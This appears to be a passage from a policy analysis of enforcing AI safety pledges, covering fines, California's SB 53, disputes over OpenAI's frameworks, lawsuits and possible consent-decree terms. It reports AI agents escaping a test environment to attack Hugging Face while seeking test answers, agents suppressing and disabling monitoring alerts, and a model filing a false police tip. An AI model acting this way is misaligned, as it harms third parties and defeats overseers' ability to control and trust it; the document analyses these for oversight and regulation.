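The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is therefore too early to tell how readily the Commission will use this power. The $5 billion penalty against Facebook came more than six years after the breach began. A penalty that is years away worries a company less, especially if the company may be ten times larger by then.

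A court could also double a fine daily, as Sand did. A fine that started at $1 million would pass Anthropic's daily revenue on the ninth day, and starting at $100,000 would delay that by only three or four days. This would suit a breach that a company can end immediately, such as refusing to publish a report or to let an evaluator in. If the company had skipped a test on a model it had already released, the court would also need to order it to withdraw the model until it had done the test.

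The Supreme Court's objection to fining the Yonkers councillors doesn't apply to company executives, who have no constituents to represent. A personal penalty could also hurt the person who approved the release, even if the same sum would mean nothing to an AI company. But while personal penalties would raise *F*, the punishment for a breach, they would also give executives more reason to hide one, which would reduce *p*, the chance of being caught.

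The threat of losing government contracts looks weaker for AI developers than the threat of losing federal grants was for Southern school boards. The average board complied only when about 72% of its usual spending per pupil was at risk. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, $200 million is about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its late-2026 rate, and investors could replace it, as Wallace offered to replace federal grants. A smaller developer that sells mainly to governments would have more to lose.

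The government can also use its contracts to press a developer to loosen its restrictions, as in the dispute over military use in which Anthropic lost its Pentagon work.

A power to stop a release removes the gain from a breach, so the regulator doesn't have to guess how large a fine would be enough. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, Amodei has proposed letting the government block risky training. Taking over an AI company, as judges have done with prison health care, seems much less promising, because its researchers could resign and an outside manager would need years to learn what they know.

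Blocking a release can also do harm. If the regulator is wrong or slow, customers lose a useful product, and a less careful competitor may take its place. A government could also block a company for political reasons. Strict time limits and a right of appeal would reduce these risks, although Arizona's appeal shows how appeals can delay a remedy that a judge thinks is urgent.

Training runs are harder to block than releases. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but a regulator would know about a dangerous training run only if the company, an employee or an embedded evaluator reported it. However, a regulator that could block only releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

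## What has happened since California bound AI developers to their own safety policies?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest thing so far to a test of AI safety pledges that a government can enforce. By September, a watchdog group had twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and state officials had concluded that the law's incident-reporting rules did not cover an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. The attorney general sued OpenAI over that attack in November, relying on older laws about business practices and public nuisance.

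### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a safety framework, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

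The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, and the risks from models it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

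| Duty | Who has it | Time limit | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | By the time of release | The public |
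| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warn of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering this | The police or another suitable authority |

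The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million, which is trivial for the leading developers. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident would break the law but seems to face no penalty under it.

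SB 53 sets no risk thresholds and prescribes no tests. It doesn't require government approval or an outside audit of frameworks or releases. A company has to hold back a dangerous model only if its own framework requires it to. The company can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the original for five years.

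Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify". SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, has them disclose evidence about how well the safeguards work, and relies on public officials to verify that evidence. But the law provides for much more disclosure than verification. It gives officials documents to read but creates nothing like a police monitor, who can pull files at random and interview staff.

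### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

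OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

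OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses. It could have settled the meaning beforehand, but it published the clarification only when it released the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous.

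A judge would have to decide whether to read unclear wording in a framework for or against the company. In contempt cases, courts resolve doubt in favour of whoever has to obey the order. Courts interpreting an ordinary contract often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. The contract rule seems a better fit for SB 53, because the company chooses every word of its framework and can amend it at will. The contempt rule would also give the most protection to companies with the vaguest frameworks.

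The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint was much easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and assigning it to one of three tiers for each. The four risks were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

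*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards mentioned the tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its other policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the governance framework explains how those practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

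This defence might work for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both documents cover. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, according to the Midas Project.

The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, it may have violated this requirement, and if it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its framework.

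Adding a few lines to a system card takes little effort, so by the earlier tests their omission suggests unwillingness. But OpenAI had little obvious reason to withhold the tiers, since it had openly placed Astra in its highest category for cyber risk. Perhaps the people who wrote the legal document did not work with those who prepare the system cards, much as police settlements have sometimes been negotiated without the officers who had to carry them out.

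SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. California could seek at most $3 million if each release is one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier is one, which would make 12 violations.

### Why the July attack fell outside SB 53

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

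Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that Hugging Face's customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

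State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Any other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so a cyberattack that injures nobody would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

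Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This requirement comes closest to covering the July attack. However, escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception, and people can reasonably disagree about how much one escape raises the chance of a catastrophe.

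A later discovery seems to fit this definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, but without naming the companies.

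Even if SB 53 had covered the July attack, it would not have required OpenAI to tell the public. The 15-day limit also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices at once. A better rule would start the limit when the company should have discovered the incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Pho). It would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit the July attack better, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had risen.

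On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and protect against cyber risks throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) described this as the first such request from a major AI developer.

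OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would include the Hugging Face attack but not an attack confined to OpenAI's own systems. It would also exclude the false tip that one of Anthropic's models submitted to the Philadelphia police, because a public tip form has no security controls to get past.

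### The attorney general's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, names both OpenAI Group, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit parent. It makes these main allegations, none of which a court has yet tested at trial:

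- OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, but removed safeguards while training and experimenting with them in a flawed environment.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out.
- It assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies.
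- It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own admission to the attorney general's office.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, about a third. The gap is troubling but does not by itself prove deception, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish the others, and "loss of control" could describe anything from a serious attack to an agent briefly opening a website it was not supposed to visit. A list describing every incident would settle this, but the state alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide one.

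OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

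OpenAI has a point about being singled out, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of its own announcement. But that doesn't answer the charge that it made misleading public statements about its testing. The reply Boone reports doesn't address the figures of 80 and 27 either.

**The legal grounds.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The claim that OpenAI misled people depends largely on what the company had promised. This partly supports the worry that penalties discourage pledges, since a developer that had never described its safeguards would be harder to accuse of deception. But a developer can engage in an unfair practice or create a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a community shares) without having promised anything.

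The public nuisance claim may be harder to win, because OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public at large. Such claims can produce large remedies, though slowly. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and other Californian local governments joined. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing the paint from homes, but after appeals they settled for $305 million in 2019.

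SB 53 does not prevent such suits because its duties add to those under other laws. The state may also have chosen which law to sue under based on the document OpenAI allegedly breached. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of not implementing the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. OpenAI had designated its other framework for SB 53, so that law may not cover this promise. The company can still face a deception claim if it advertised the promise to the public.

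The state wants a judge to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, and make OpenAI return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500).

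The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation, under this law and a related advertising law. But the orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more for AI safety than the money.

### Other agreements, suits and state laws

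California already had a safety agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025 the company wanted to reorganise its finances and ownership. The attorney general could have opposed the plan because a charity controlled OpenAI, but instead signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. According to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and remain in California.

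California had bargaining power because OpenAI wanted the state not to oppose the plan, much as merging companies want something from the government when they sign a consent decree. The state gave up much of that power when it agreed to this. A memorandum is also weaker than a consent decree, because a judge can't punish a breach of it as contempt. Even in a decree, a general promise to "prioritise" safety would be hard to enforce unless it came with more specific terms.

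Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that the five developers have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. The groups want a court order rather than damages. They cite incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, so the objection about singling out one company doesn't apply to this case.

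Much of their evidence consists of the developers' own warnings. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If companies lose lawsuits because of such warnings, their lawyers may advise them to stop giving any, and the public would know less about the danger.

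Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging. But an order as broad as the complaint would affect a whole industry, and a judge may hesitate to issue one over incidents that have so far caused limited harm.

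A private suit does have the advantage, as in the California prison cases, that a future attorney general can't drop it.

Ziosi reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, the New York law she signed in December 2025 sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With several states involved, developers are less likely to escape enforcement because one attorney general loses interest. Congress could still override all of these laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

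### What a consent decree could contain

If OpenAI settles with California, the parties could ask the judge to enter their agreement as a stipulated judgment, the state's usual form of consent decree. OpenAI would not have to admit any of the state's allegations. Each of the illustrative terms below is based on one of those allegations.

| Allegation | Possible term | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
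| Agents got out of a flawed test environment | OpenAI will not test a model with advanced cyber capabilities until outside engineers have tried and failed to break out of the environment | The engineers send a signed report to the court |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI will monitor every such test and stop it within 30 minutes of a serious alert, unless staff establish that the alert is false | OpenAI keeps tamper-proof logs of alerts and stops |
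| OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents | OpenAI will report every incident to the attorney general within 72 hours and publish a list each month | A monitor compares the list with the logs |
| OpenAI did not follow its own policies | The monitoring promises in the Preparedness Framework become terms of the decree | A monitor grades each promise separately for policy, training and practice |
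| OpenAI withheld information from investigators | An independent monitor can see staff, records and unreleased models | The judge decides disputes about access and redactions |

The decree would have to define "incident", or the two sides could spend years arguing about the word, as Chicago did over "timely". One workable definition is any action an agent takes on a system that OpenAI had not authorised it to use. This would include trivial cases, but the monitor could sort them by severity, and OpenAI would not decide alone which ones to leave out.

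The monitor could also estimate how many incidents OpenAI had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that OpenAI lists 80 incidents, and that the monitor independently searches a sample of the logs and finds 20, of which 15 are on OpenAI's list. The list then seems to contain about three-quarters of all incidents, so the estimated total is

80 × 20 ÷ 15 ≈ 107.

About 27 incidents would be missing from the list. The real number could be higher, because both searches will tend to find the most obvious cases and miss the well-hidden ones.

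Tests are much more frequent than product launches, so a monitor can sample them, which a handful of launches would not allow. Their frequency also suggests a better standard for ending the decree than the two years usual in police cases. The judge could end it after a minimum period, such as a year, and a minimum number of high-risk tests without a serious unreported incident, so that OpenAI could not get out of the decree just by waiting.

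OpenAI would need the judge's approval to loosen any safeguard the decree covers. The judge would have to rule within days, or OpenAI might have to keep a safeguard that no longer suited its newest models.

Penalties would need particular attention. California law sets a maximum of $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, counting each day of a continuing breach separately, and a leading AI developer would hardly notice that amount. The parties could agree on much larger daily sums in the decree. They could also agree that OpenAI must suspend the kind of test involved until the monitor confirms that the company has fixed the problem, which would be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

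OpenAI could fairly object that such a decree would slow it down but not its competitors. California could reduce this disadvantage by seeking the same terms from other developers whose agents have escaped, much as the Justice Department used nearly the same reforms for one police department after another.
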